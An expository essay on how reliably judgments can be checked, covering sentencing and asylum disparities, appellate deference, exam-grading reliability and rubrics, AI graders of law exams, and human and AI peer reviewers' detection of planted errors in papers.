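Judges often disagree about the same case, despite their expertise. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 federal judges to sentence the same 20 offenders based on identical written reports. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison.

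The judges never saw the offenders, and they might have disagreed less, or more, after a real hearing. Studies of actual decisions avoid this problem, but the judges in them decide different cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared judges in the same immigration courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

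If the two judges received similar cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. If each applicant either qualified for asylum or didn't, the judges' error rates must have averaged at least 41%. The figures don't show which judge was wrong more often. To find out, someone would have to decide the cases correctly, because there is no list of correct decisions to check against.

Reading a judge's written reasons may not help much in checking a decision. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied the defendant's personal characteristics, which were legally irrelevant, and whether a precedent favored the defendant. The personal characteristics affected the judges' decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. But the judges'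 written reasons discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant's characteristics, so someone who checked only the reasons would have missed an important influence on the result.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with the AI model GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). The model did the opposite, following precedent and not being swayed by sympathy for the defendant. Many people would want this from a judge on a question of law, but it is less clearly a virtue in sentencing, where judges are supposed to consider the individual defendant. The experiment could measure what influenced the model, but whether its decisions were better depends on what judges ought to do. Running the same model on every case might also make sentences more consistent without making them fairer.

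### What appeal courts check

Appeals courts review other judges' decisions, and how much they defer depends on the issue. In the United States, they decide questions of law afresh but overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court can't reverse a plausible finding just because it would have weighed the evidence differently. Appeals courts also defer on matters of discretion, such as the length of a sentence. Under *Gall v. United States* (2007), they first check for procedural mistakes, such as miscalculating the recommended range, and then decide whether the sentence is reasonable. They can find a sentence reasonable even if they would have chosen a different one.

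Procedure is the part of a decision that reviewers can most easily check without making the decision again. They can see whether the judge calculated the sentencing range and gave reasons without forming a view on the right sentence. Similarly, the Georgia Supreme Court could tell in Payne's case that an order resting on nonexistent cases was defective, so it sent the question back without deciding whether she should get a new trial.

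When appeal judges closely review a question of law, they work out the answer again. This is practical because the lawyers have narrowed the dispute to a few questions and set out the arguments on both sides, and the judges have everything they need in writing. The review still takes less work than the original case, but mainly because the judges can skip the rest of the trial.

Findings of fact are harder for appeal judges to check because the trial judge heard the witnesses and they did not. To check properly whether a witness was believable, they would have to hear the testimony themselves, which would mean repeating part of the trial. With a written transcript, they can catch a finding that contradicts the documents, but they can't tell when the trial judge misjudged an honest witness who seemed nervous.

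Sentences are also difficult to check because an appeal judge who read the whole file and preferred seven years to five would only be giving a second opinion, and nothing in the file would show that it was better than the first. Appeals courts also defer for practical reasons, such as keeping appeals short and letting cases end, so deference doesn't prove that discretionary decisions are impossible to check. But it does limit what a successful check means, because an appeals court that upholds a five-year sentence has found it acceptable and might have upheld seven years as well.

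Congress made criminal sentences easier to check by changing the standard they were judged against. A 1984 law led to guidelines that gave judges a sentencing range based on the offense and the offender's criminal record. The guidelines were binding from 1987 until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. An appeals court could compare a sentence with the published range to confirm that the judge had applied it correctly, but not that the range itself was right.

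## Grading essays and exam answers

Exam boards give graders a model answer or a list of points to reward, which fixes a standard in advance, as sentencing guidelines do. Exams are easier to study than court cases because researchers can ask dozens of people to grade the same answer.

### How far graders agree

In the 1960s, 16 American law schools put the same one-hour essay question in their final exams on contract law. For *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968), Klein and Hart collected five answers from each school and had 17 professors grade all 80 on a five-point scale, without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades (the intraclass correlation) was 0.58, so individual taste and chance accounted for about 42% of the variation. The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

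In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("a different grade every time"), Hufeld had 23 people grade practice exams by 15 law students in Munich. Each exam received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a proposed solution but no instructions on how to award points. The German scale runs from 0 to 18, with 4 as the pass mark. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades were within a point of the exam's average.

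The gap between the highest and lowest grades overstates the risk to one student, because it grows with the number of graders. If the grades for each exam followed a bell curve, a range of 6.47 points among 15 or 16 graders would mean that two random graders differ by about two points on average. A two-point difference is still enough to fail a student whom another grader would have passed.

Graders of ordinary essays disagree too. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had many readers grade the same student papers and found that more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or readers' personal preferences.

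English exam boards check examiners' marks against those of senior examiners. As *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), by England's exam regulator Ofqual, explains, senior examiners agree on a "definitive" mark for certain answers, and the boards place these answers unannounced in other examiners' work. Ofqual's later update, also called *Marking consistency metrics*, estimates that a student's chance of getting the grade the senior examiners would have given ranges from 96% in one mathematics qualification to 52% in one English language and literature qualification. For single exam papers, Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* puts the figure at just over 62% in history and above 85% in physics.

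When the chance of getting the senior examiners' grade is 52%, the other 48% of grades may still be reasonable, because the same answer may deserve any of several marks and a difference of one mark can change the grade. Ofqual considers marking generally good and about as consistent as in other countries. Still, examiners in the same system agree much more about mathematics than about English, which supports the view that the difficulty of checking depends on the task.

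### What averaging can and can't remove

The increase from 0.58 to 0.96 in the American study follows from a simple formula. Suppose that each grade combines a part that all graders share with a random error of the grader's own. If the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variation in single grades, error accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging the grades of k people leaves the shared part alone but divides the variance of the error by k, so

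reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.58 and 17 professors, it gives 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96. Two professors would reach 0.73 and three would reach 0.81, so the first few extra graders help most.

Averaging reduces random error but not a bias that the graders share. If all 17 professors gave long answers half a point too much, the formula would count their shared mistake as reliability.

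Klein and Hart found that the average grade correlated 0.56 with the length of an answer and 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting. Longer answers may have deserved higher grades, because they can cover more of the law. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) studied the same set of essays in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* and found that students got high grades for writing about major issues and for arguing both sides. Rewarding neat handwriting is harder to defend, though stronger students may have written more neatly. Researchers could test whether the handwriting itself affected grades by giving professors the same essay in neat and untidy handwriting, but not by adding more professors.

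Klein and Hart also found a correlation of 0.71 between students' grades on the essay and their grades in the course. So the essay grades probably measured something about the students that lasts longer than an hour. But professors also gave the course grades, and they may have had the same preferences.

Averaging also works for AI graders if they make different mistakes. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, cite a comparison of 27 models on German law exams. Several models together agreed with the examiners more than any single model did, by up to 0.15 on a version of kappa. By contrast, repeated votes by one model hardly helped on the olympiad proofs that Pandit and colleagues studied.

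### How a rubric raises agreement

A task-specific rubric lists what an answer to one question should contain. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) draws such lists from Korean court judgments. In one case, a family claimed on an accident policy after a death, and the insurer had to pay only if the accident was sudden, unexpected and external. A grader therefore checks whether an answer addresses whether the cause was external, for example choking rather than an existing illness, and whether it reaches the court's conclusion.

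Two groups of lawyers used these lists to score AI models' answers to 44 cases, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.87. Agreement may have been this high partly because Lee and colleagues included only cases in which the law dictated the outcome and excluded those where the judge had discretion, such as over a prison sentence. The court's conclusions also count as correct in the lists.

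Rubrics help graders agree on ordinary exams too. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025), people graded a German mock exam with or without a scheme that assigned points to each step. The spread between graders was 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers.

AI graders usually benefit from a rubric too. Nagl describes a study in which GPT-5 graded German law exams. When it received both a sample solution and a grading scheme, its agreement with the human graders rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, measured by weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily. The scheme helped more than the solution. But GPT-5.1 agreed less with the human graders when it received the same material.

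A rubric probably raises agreement because, like the checklist for default judgments, it replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. It also fixes how much each one counts. But the narrow questions may leave out some of what makes an answer good. Nagl points out that graders agree more on yes-or-no criteria partly because those criteria discard information. For example, a student who mentions a deadline in passing and one who explains why it decides the case would both get a "yes".

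Grading with a rubric can also miss an error serious enough to fail an answer. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, AI models took an exam for candidates to an appeals board for public contracts. The exam committee failed all three of their draft judgments for fundamental errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same drafts between 85 and 90.

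### Comparing answers in pairs

Graders can also compare answers in pairs, as people did with the clips of Christiano and colleagues' robot. Software turns their choices into a ranking, so strict and lenient graders don't have to agree on marks.

The best evidence for this method in law comes from JudgmentBench, another study in Nagl's review. The researchers prompted AI models to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practicing attorneys judged the answers. The attorneys' pairwise choices correlated with the intended order at 0.91, while their rubric scores correlated at only 0.15. An AI grader also did better with pairwise choices than with rubric scores, but by much less (0.38 compared with 0.20).

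The test may have favored comparison, because the better answers were better in every respect. Real exam answers often have different strengths, so a grader has to weigh, for example, a missed issue against a weak argument. Also, no one had checked beforehand that the rubrics worked on graded answers. When GPT-5 graded 205 scripts from four American law exams, comparing them in pairs with the professor's rubric was no better than scoring them with it. *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, a summary of Ofqual's research, reports that pairwise comparison, ranking several answers at once and ordinary marking all produced very similar orders for long answers in school exams.

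A ranking also doesn't show which answers are good enough, so somebody has to set the pass mark. A student who asks why she failed learns only that graders preferred other essays. Comparing every pair among 100 essays would take 4,950 comparisons. Software can greatly reduce that number, but each comparison still requires reading two essays.

### Where the rules were silent

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a rubric doesn't settle the grade. Three trained examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers, five to each of three questions. Every grader received the question, a model answer and the Bar Council's official grading rules.

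The three examiners agreed well on the ten answers to the first and third questions, with an alpha of 0.75. The three models that the researchers studied most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, also had an alpha of 0.75 among themselves. On the five answers to the second question, the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34, which means they disagreed more than chance would predict. The main cause was three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that was decisive in the reference answer.

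In one of these answers, a student correctly concluded that a supplier could demand payment for refrigerators from a company whose directors had changed. The student argued from the general rule about such changes and seemed to understand that the supplier had acted in good faith, but never cited the section that protects good-faith suppliers. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The rules don't specify which range applies to an answer with this gap. One examiner gave this answer 1 point, and the others gave it 7 and 8.

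| Answer | Strict examiner | Other two examiners | Three main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator answer | 1 | 7 and 8 | 5.5 to 6 |
| Second disputed answer | 1 | 7 and 7 | 5.5 to 7 |
| Third disputed answer | 2 | 6 and 6.5 | 5.5 to 6 |
| Average of the other 12 answers | 5.5 | 6.3 and 6.1 | 5.9 to 6.3 |

The examiners and the three main models all detected the missing citation but gave it different weight, so rereading the answer more carefully wouldn't have helped.

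Of the 26 models, 22 gave the disputed answers an average of at least 5 points, in or near the range of the two more generous examiners. Another three gave an average between 4.5 and 5. No model reproduced the strict examiner's reading. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close, and it was inconsistent, giving the three answers 5.5, 1 and 0.5 points.

This agreement doesn't make the generous reading right. Only two of the three examiners favored it, and 26 models trained on similar text are far from 26 independent opinions. If the Bar Council decided that the strict examiner had been right, nearly all the models would turn out to have misgraded these answers, and nobody could have detected the error from their agreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that developers often choose the AI grader that agrees best with the average human grade. They would therefore tend to reject a model that shared the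 strict examiner's view.

We can't tell from the study how often models miss a minority reading, because it found only one, held by one examiner on three answers to one question. The models also agreed less on the 12 undisputed answers than the results for the three main models suggest. Their average scores on those answers ranged from 4.7 to 7.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5.

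### Does a grader need to be able to write the answer?

Klein and Hart also asked two laypeople to grade the contract law essays. The average of their grades correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average. If the professors' errors were independent, the average of two professors would correlate at about 0.84 with the average of the rest. So the laypeople did worse than professors but far better than chance, although they presumably couldn't have written a good answer.

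A combination of the student's law school admission test score and the length of the answer, neither of which requires reading the essay, had a correlation of 0.68 with the professors' average grade, slightly higher than the laypeople's grades did. The laypeople may have rewarded length and clear writing, which often go with good legal analysis, rather than recognizing the analysis itself. If so, a long, clear essay about the wrong law would easily have fooled them.

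The Thai study could also test this question on AI models because eight of the 26 had taken the exam themselves. The examiners graded the models' answers alongside those of 42 people without knowing that any came from AI. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 20 points out of 30, and Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, with 8. When the models graded, Grok's grades leaned most strongly toward those of the two generous examiners, while the best exam takers' grades leaned only slightly that way. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that a model's exam rank didn't predict how it graded.

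But taking one side of a dispute isn't the same as grading well. On the study's own figures, the grades from the three models with the best exam results had an average correlation of 0.63 with the examiners' grades, compared with 0.42 for the other five. With only eight models and 15 answers, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the ability to write good answers is irrelevant to grading them.

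The researchers also gave all the models a reference answer. When they removed it, alpha among the three main models fell from 0.77 to 0.47, a bigger drop than when they removed the grading rules. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o judged answers to finance questions much better when it had an expert's answer to compare them with.

Graders need subject knowledge even when they have a detailed rubric. Using Lee and colleagues' lists of issues, the GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74, but the smallest Gemma 3 model reached only 0.20. In a closer look at one of the Gemini models, most of its mistakes were too generous, because it accepted legal concepts that resembled the right one. A grader who doesn't know the difference between two concepts can't tell which one a student has used, even if the rubric lists the right one.

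For this reason, AI-written answers may be especially hard to grade. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three experts graded each of 45 solutions to German law cases without knowing who or what had written it. The reliability was 0.63 for one expert's grades and, by the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.84 for the average of three. GPT-5.4-mini also graded the solutions, using a reference solution and ten general criteria. Its grades correlated with the experts' average at 0.76 for solutions written by people, but only 0.64 for those written by AI.

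In a stricter test, Nagl and colleagues asked whether the model could replace an individual expert, by checking whether the model's grades or that expert's were closer to the other experts' grades. The model passed this test against three of the five experts on solutions written by people, but against none of them on solutions written by AI. The other five AI judges they tried also did worse on AI-written work.

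Only 15 of the 45 solutions came from AI, so these figures are rough, but they are consistent with good form masking weak reasoning in AI solutions. In the wider set of cases, some weaker models wrote well-organized solutions based on the wrong law, and some of the strongest wrote more than 2,000 words with little depth. An AI grader validated on students' essays may therefore do worse on essays written by other models.

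Disagreement between human and AI graders can be useful because it shows which answers are worth rechecking. In Universität Passau's *Statistiken zur KI-Korrektur im Klausurenkurs*, a human grader gave one practice exam 2 points, while the highest of the other grades was 8. A professor who reviewed the exam put it on the border between 5 and 6 and found the human grader much too strict. When researchers reviewed the largest disagreements between GPT-5 and the professors on the American law exams, they found that both had made mistakes.

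### The judgments that move into the rubric

The Thai Bar Council could prevent the dispute over the refrigerator answer by adding one rule to the rubric, such as a maximum of 6 points for any answer that doesn't cite the decisive section. Graders would then only need to look for the citation. But the people who write the rubric would have to decide how much the citation matters, which is the question that divided the examiners.

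The author also has to foresee good answers that differ from the model answer. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide for law exam graders, says that solution outlines often contain only one possible route and that any well-reasoned solution can earn a good grade. German courts forbid examiners from marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong.

It is difficult to write a points scheme for a question with more than one defensible answer. Nagl describes a case in which question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student with a good argument for "no" never reaches B. If the total stays at 10, she can get at most 4 points even if she makes no mistakes. If the grader scales her 4 out of 4 up to full marks, she gets a perfect score for less than half the work. To choose a fair rule, whoever writes the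 scheme has to know whether "no" is defensible, which means working through the case at least as thoroughly as a good student would.

Moving decisions from graders to a rubric also moves the mistakes. A careless grader harms the students whose papers he grades, while a rubric that omits a valid solution harms every student who used that solution. Graders following the rubric will agree on those students' scores, so high reliability won't reveal the problem. Nagl recommends that examiners who find such a gap correct the rubric and regrade every affected paper.

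AI models can draft rubrics, but in the comparisons that Nagl reviews, these drafts were worse than the ones experts wrote. For one Chinese set of legal tasks, experts needed about three hours to prepare each task and its rubric. That is little time per answer when the same rubric is used to grade many answers. But for a one-of-a-kind piece of work, an expert might as well spend the three hours judging the work itself.

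## Peer review of research

Journals and academic conferences usually ask a few researchers to review a paper before publishing it. The reviewers look for errors, suggest improvements and judge whether the paper matters. They could be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Unlike exam graders, they have no model answer, because the paper is supposed to report something new.

### Finding planted errors

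The easiest way to learn whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the British Medical Journal (BMJ) was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this average.

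*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial, in which 607 BMJ reviewers were given three papers with nine major errors planted in each. They found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received short training between papers, which helped only slightly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes another trial, in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results did not support the conclusions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that only one of 79 human reviews at a machine learning conference caught an inserted flaw.

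Journals use several reviewers partly because a single reviewer misses many errors. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, and they miss errors independently, three reviewers will find about 64% between them (1 − 0.71³). But they probably find fewer, because some errors are easier to see than others. In all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers, reviewers most often noticed the same error, a bias in how the trial assigned patients to treatments.

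Reviewing a paper takes far less time than writing one, but a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that the paper has none. Confirming an error is much easier than finding it. For example, if a reviewer reports that a trial assigned patients to groups unfairly, an editor can check the methods section.

Reviewers also seem to look harder for errors when they don't like the result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes an experiment in which 210 reviewers received one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive version, though the methods were the same.

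A checklist may help reviewers more than training does. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers used an online tool that listed what a trial report should contain. They also checked whether the authors had switched the trial's main outcome, for example by planning to count deaths and then reporting symptoms. A reviewer can detect a switch by comparing the paper with the trial's public registration, which records the planned outcome.

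The junior researchers caught 61% of the switches, compared with 11% for the journals' usual process. But they also reported a switch in 23% of the papers that had none, compared with 2% for the usual process. If 30 of 100 papers contained a switch, the usual process would catch about three and raise one false alarm, while the junior researchers would catch 18 and raise 16 false alarms. An editor could recheck the 34 papers flagged by the junior researchers against their registrations fairly quickly.

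### What AI reviewers catch

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four AI models to review 200 articles that 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, published in 2026. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, so the other two averaged 92.5%.

An editor learns nothing from a model that gives every paper the same verdict. The harshest and most lenient models disagreed on 82.5% of the articles. As with the asylum judges, this disagreement doesn't show which of them was wrong more often. Good journals publish papers with serious faults, so some of the harsh verdicts may have been right.

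Hamroun tested the models more reliably by inserting one methodological or statistical flaw into each article. The models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

Other AI reviewers have been far too lenient. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than 25% of submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two-thirds. The models had no target acceptance rate to indicate how selective to be, so their verdicts may be a poor measure of how well they can spot particular faults.

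*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested only the ability to catch errors, by planting 100 of them in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and the weakest of the 11 systems and settings tested, a commercial review tool, caught 30. All 11 together caught 93, but running the same model three times added nothing. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a checker from a different model family helps most.

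All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Chen and colleagues also found that models had trouble spotting omissions when they checked lists of words.

GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, so an author would have to read about 51 comments to learn of the seven planted errors it caught per paper on average. Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were correct.

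Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms as well as detection. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had AI systems review altered and clean copies. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Detection depended most on the choice of model. With a one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. A 978-line instruction raised Gemini's detection rate to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

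Misrepresented citations were hard to catch, as they are in law. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, caught 46.7% of them in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical was the only system required to retrieve the cited papers. In machine learning, several systems did at least as well as Skepthical, probably because the models had been trained on more of that field's literature.

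| Study | Reviewers | Planted errors per copy | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee | BMJ reviewers | 8 | 25% on average |
| Schroter and colleagues | BMJ reviewers | 9 major | 29–33% on average |
| Hamroun | 4 AI models | 1 | 17–61%, depending on the model |
| Litvak | 11 AI systems and settings | 10 | 30–71%, depending on the system |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 12 AI systems | Up to 4 | 2–81%, depending on the system and field |

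The best AI systems probably catch more planted errors than a typical human reviewer, but the results aren't directly comparable because each team chose how subtle to make its errors. The errors in Litvak's first set were so easy to spot that the models found almost all of them.

Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes SPOT, a 2025 test that uses 91 errors in published papers, all confirmed by the papers' own authors. No model found more than 21.1% of these errors, and at least 93% of the problems each model reported were not among the 91. Newer models would probably do better. But these errors were likely to be the less obvious ones, because the authors and the journals' reviewers had already missed them.

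### Faults that don't show in the paper

Any careful reader can find signs of some serious problems in a paper. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones. Scientists who didn't know which reports had been retracted found 348 discrepancies, such as arithmetical errors, in the retracted reports and 131 in the others. The odds of retraction were 5.7 times as high for a report with a discrepancy as for one without.

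A discrepancy is still weak evidence against any particular paper. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, journals retracted about 0.2% of papers published in 2022. Even if a discrepancy multiplied the odds of retraction by 5.7, journals would retract only about 1% of papers with one.

Other problems don't show in the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a test in which Luo and colleagues had auditors look for hidden failures of method in research done by AI systems. Half the cases contained a failure, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time with records of how the systems had done the work.

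The auditors' main problem was therefore missing information, which they could not recover by reading more carefully. Human researchers can hide failures too. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, gives the example of two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk that passed review at *Science*. The reviewers could judge whether the reported data supported the claims, but not whether the data were real.

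### Suggesting improvements

A reviewer who suggests an improvement is generating something for the author to check. This is easier than looking for hidden faults, because the author knows the work well and can ignore bad advice, so the reviewer can be useful without being right every time.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. The sample was 134 reviews of 124 papers submitted to the service between 2019 and 2026, including statistical, mathematical and qualitative research. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

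Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had only the anonymized manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions. In the other, it had a prompt designed for AI and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews without knowing which was which. It judged them overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and framing. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI review won every overall comparison. When GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript, the AI review won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons.

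An AI judge might prefer AI reviews for their style. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. They also asked three former journal editors to judge ten of the pairs. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors, who didn't know AI was involved, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. With only ten pairs, one or two unusual papers could have changed that figure noticeably.

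The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews, and they cited no invented sources. But King and Worthington state that they didn't measure how much the papers improved when authors revised them, or what would happen if journals in general switched to AI reviewing. Their study shows that the AI reviews looked better to informed readers and were more accurate about the manuscripts, but not that following their advice leads to better research.

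King and Worthington cite two studies that compared AI and human reviews of journal manuscripts and got opposite results. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok studied 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors at a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

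These studies' results may differ because they used different models, or because one measured the range of points raised and the other measured ratings of quality. A review can score well on quality while raising the same points as other AI reviews. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a study in which 45 scientists judged reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human review 48.2%. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct, unlike Claude's in King and Worthington's study, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did. A journal that replaced three human reviewers with three models might therefore get better reports but a narrower range of ideas.

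The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI review to at least two human reviews for each of 22,977 papers submitted to its 2026 conference. Verma reports that about half of the committee members who answered a survey thought the AI had found issues that people would have missed, but only about one in seven said it had changed their evaluation of a paper.

### Judging whether a paper matters

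In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of the AI conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23%, which matches Leike's figure of 77% agreement.

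The 2021 committees accepted about 22.7% of the papers, which puts Cohen's kappa at about 0.34. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. These count as agreements even though neither committee made a final decision on them. Without them, kappa is about 0.31.

In both experiments, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 committees agreed even less about which papers were best. One selected 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Some of the disagreement involved borderline papers, and the overall rate falls from 23% to 16% if near misses count as agreement. But in 24 cases, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

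More time with the papers might not have helped reviewers much. Co-authors presumably understood their work better than any reviewer, but Beygelzimer and colleagues also report that when co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed on relative merits about a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how strict each reviewer was, about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from quality that reviewers agreed on and half from individual opinion. If so, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the average scores of two three-person committees would correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee discuss papers, which may make their scores more alike than those of reviewers who never meet.

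The committees' scores also predicted influence poorly. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations of the 414 accepted papers. The correlation between a paper's score and its citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which could easily be chance. For 680 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones.

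That conclusion may be too strong, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation with citations smaller. Suppose scores predict citations equally well in both groups but vary half as much among accepted papers. The correlation of 0.22 would then shrink to about 0.11, and the measured 0.05 isn't clearly different from that. Reviewers may have had a weak ability to recognize influential papers, but this ability was hard to detect among the accepted ones.

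Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance. Reviewers answered a separate question about whether a paper could have a major impact, and their answers correlated with accepted papers' citations at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear papers are easier to review confidently and easier to cite.

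They also warn against making reviewers agree for its own sake. If committees make different mistakes, another may accept an unusual paper that the first rejected. If journals all used similar AI reviewers, they could all reject the same good papers.

Novelty is easier to check than the other parts of a result's importance, though many new results are unimportant. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a tool that searches earlier work for a paper's claims. In a test with planted earlier claims, the tool found every exact copy, nearly all paraphrases and about three-quarters of the results that were spread across several papers, with no false alarms.

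### Replication and later use

Scientists can also check a result by repeating the study, which is called replication. This can expose errors that a reviewer can't see in the paper, such as a lucky sample, a contaminated test tube or invented data. The Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reported repeats of 100 studies that psychology journals had published in 2008. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one. One failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since chance or a small difference in procedure can change a result. But reviewers had approved all of these papers, so their approval was a poor guide to which effects would appear again.

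The answers came about seven years after publication, and in other fields they can take longer or never come. Researchers in the *Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology* set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. After eight years, they had completed 50, from 23 papers. The papers described none of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the researchers to design a repeat without asking the original authors for more.

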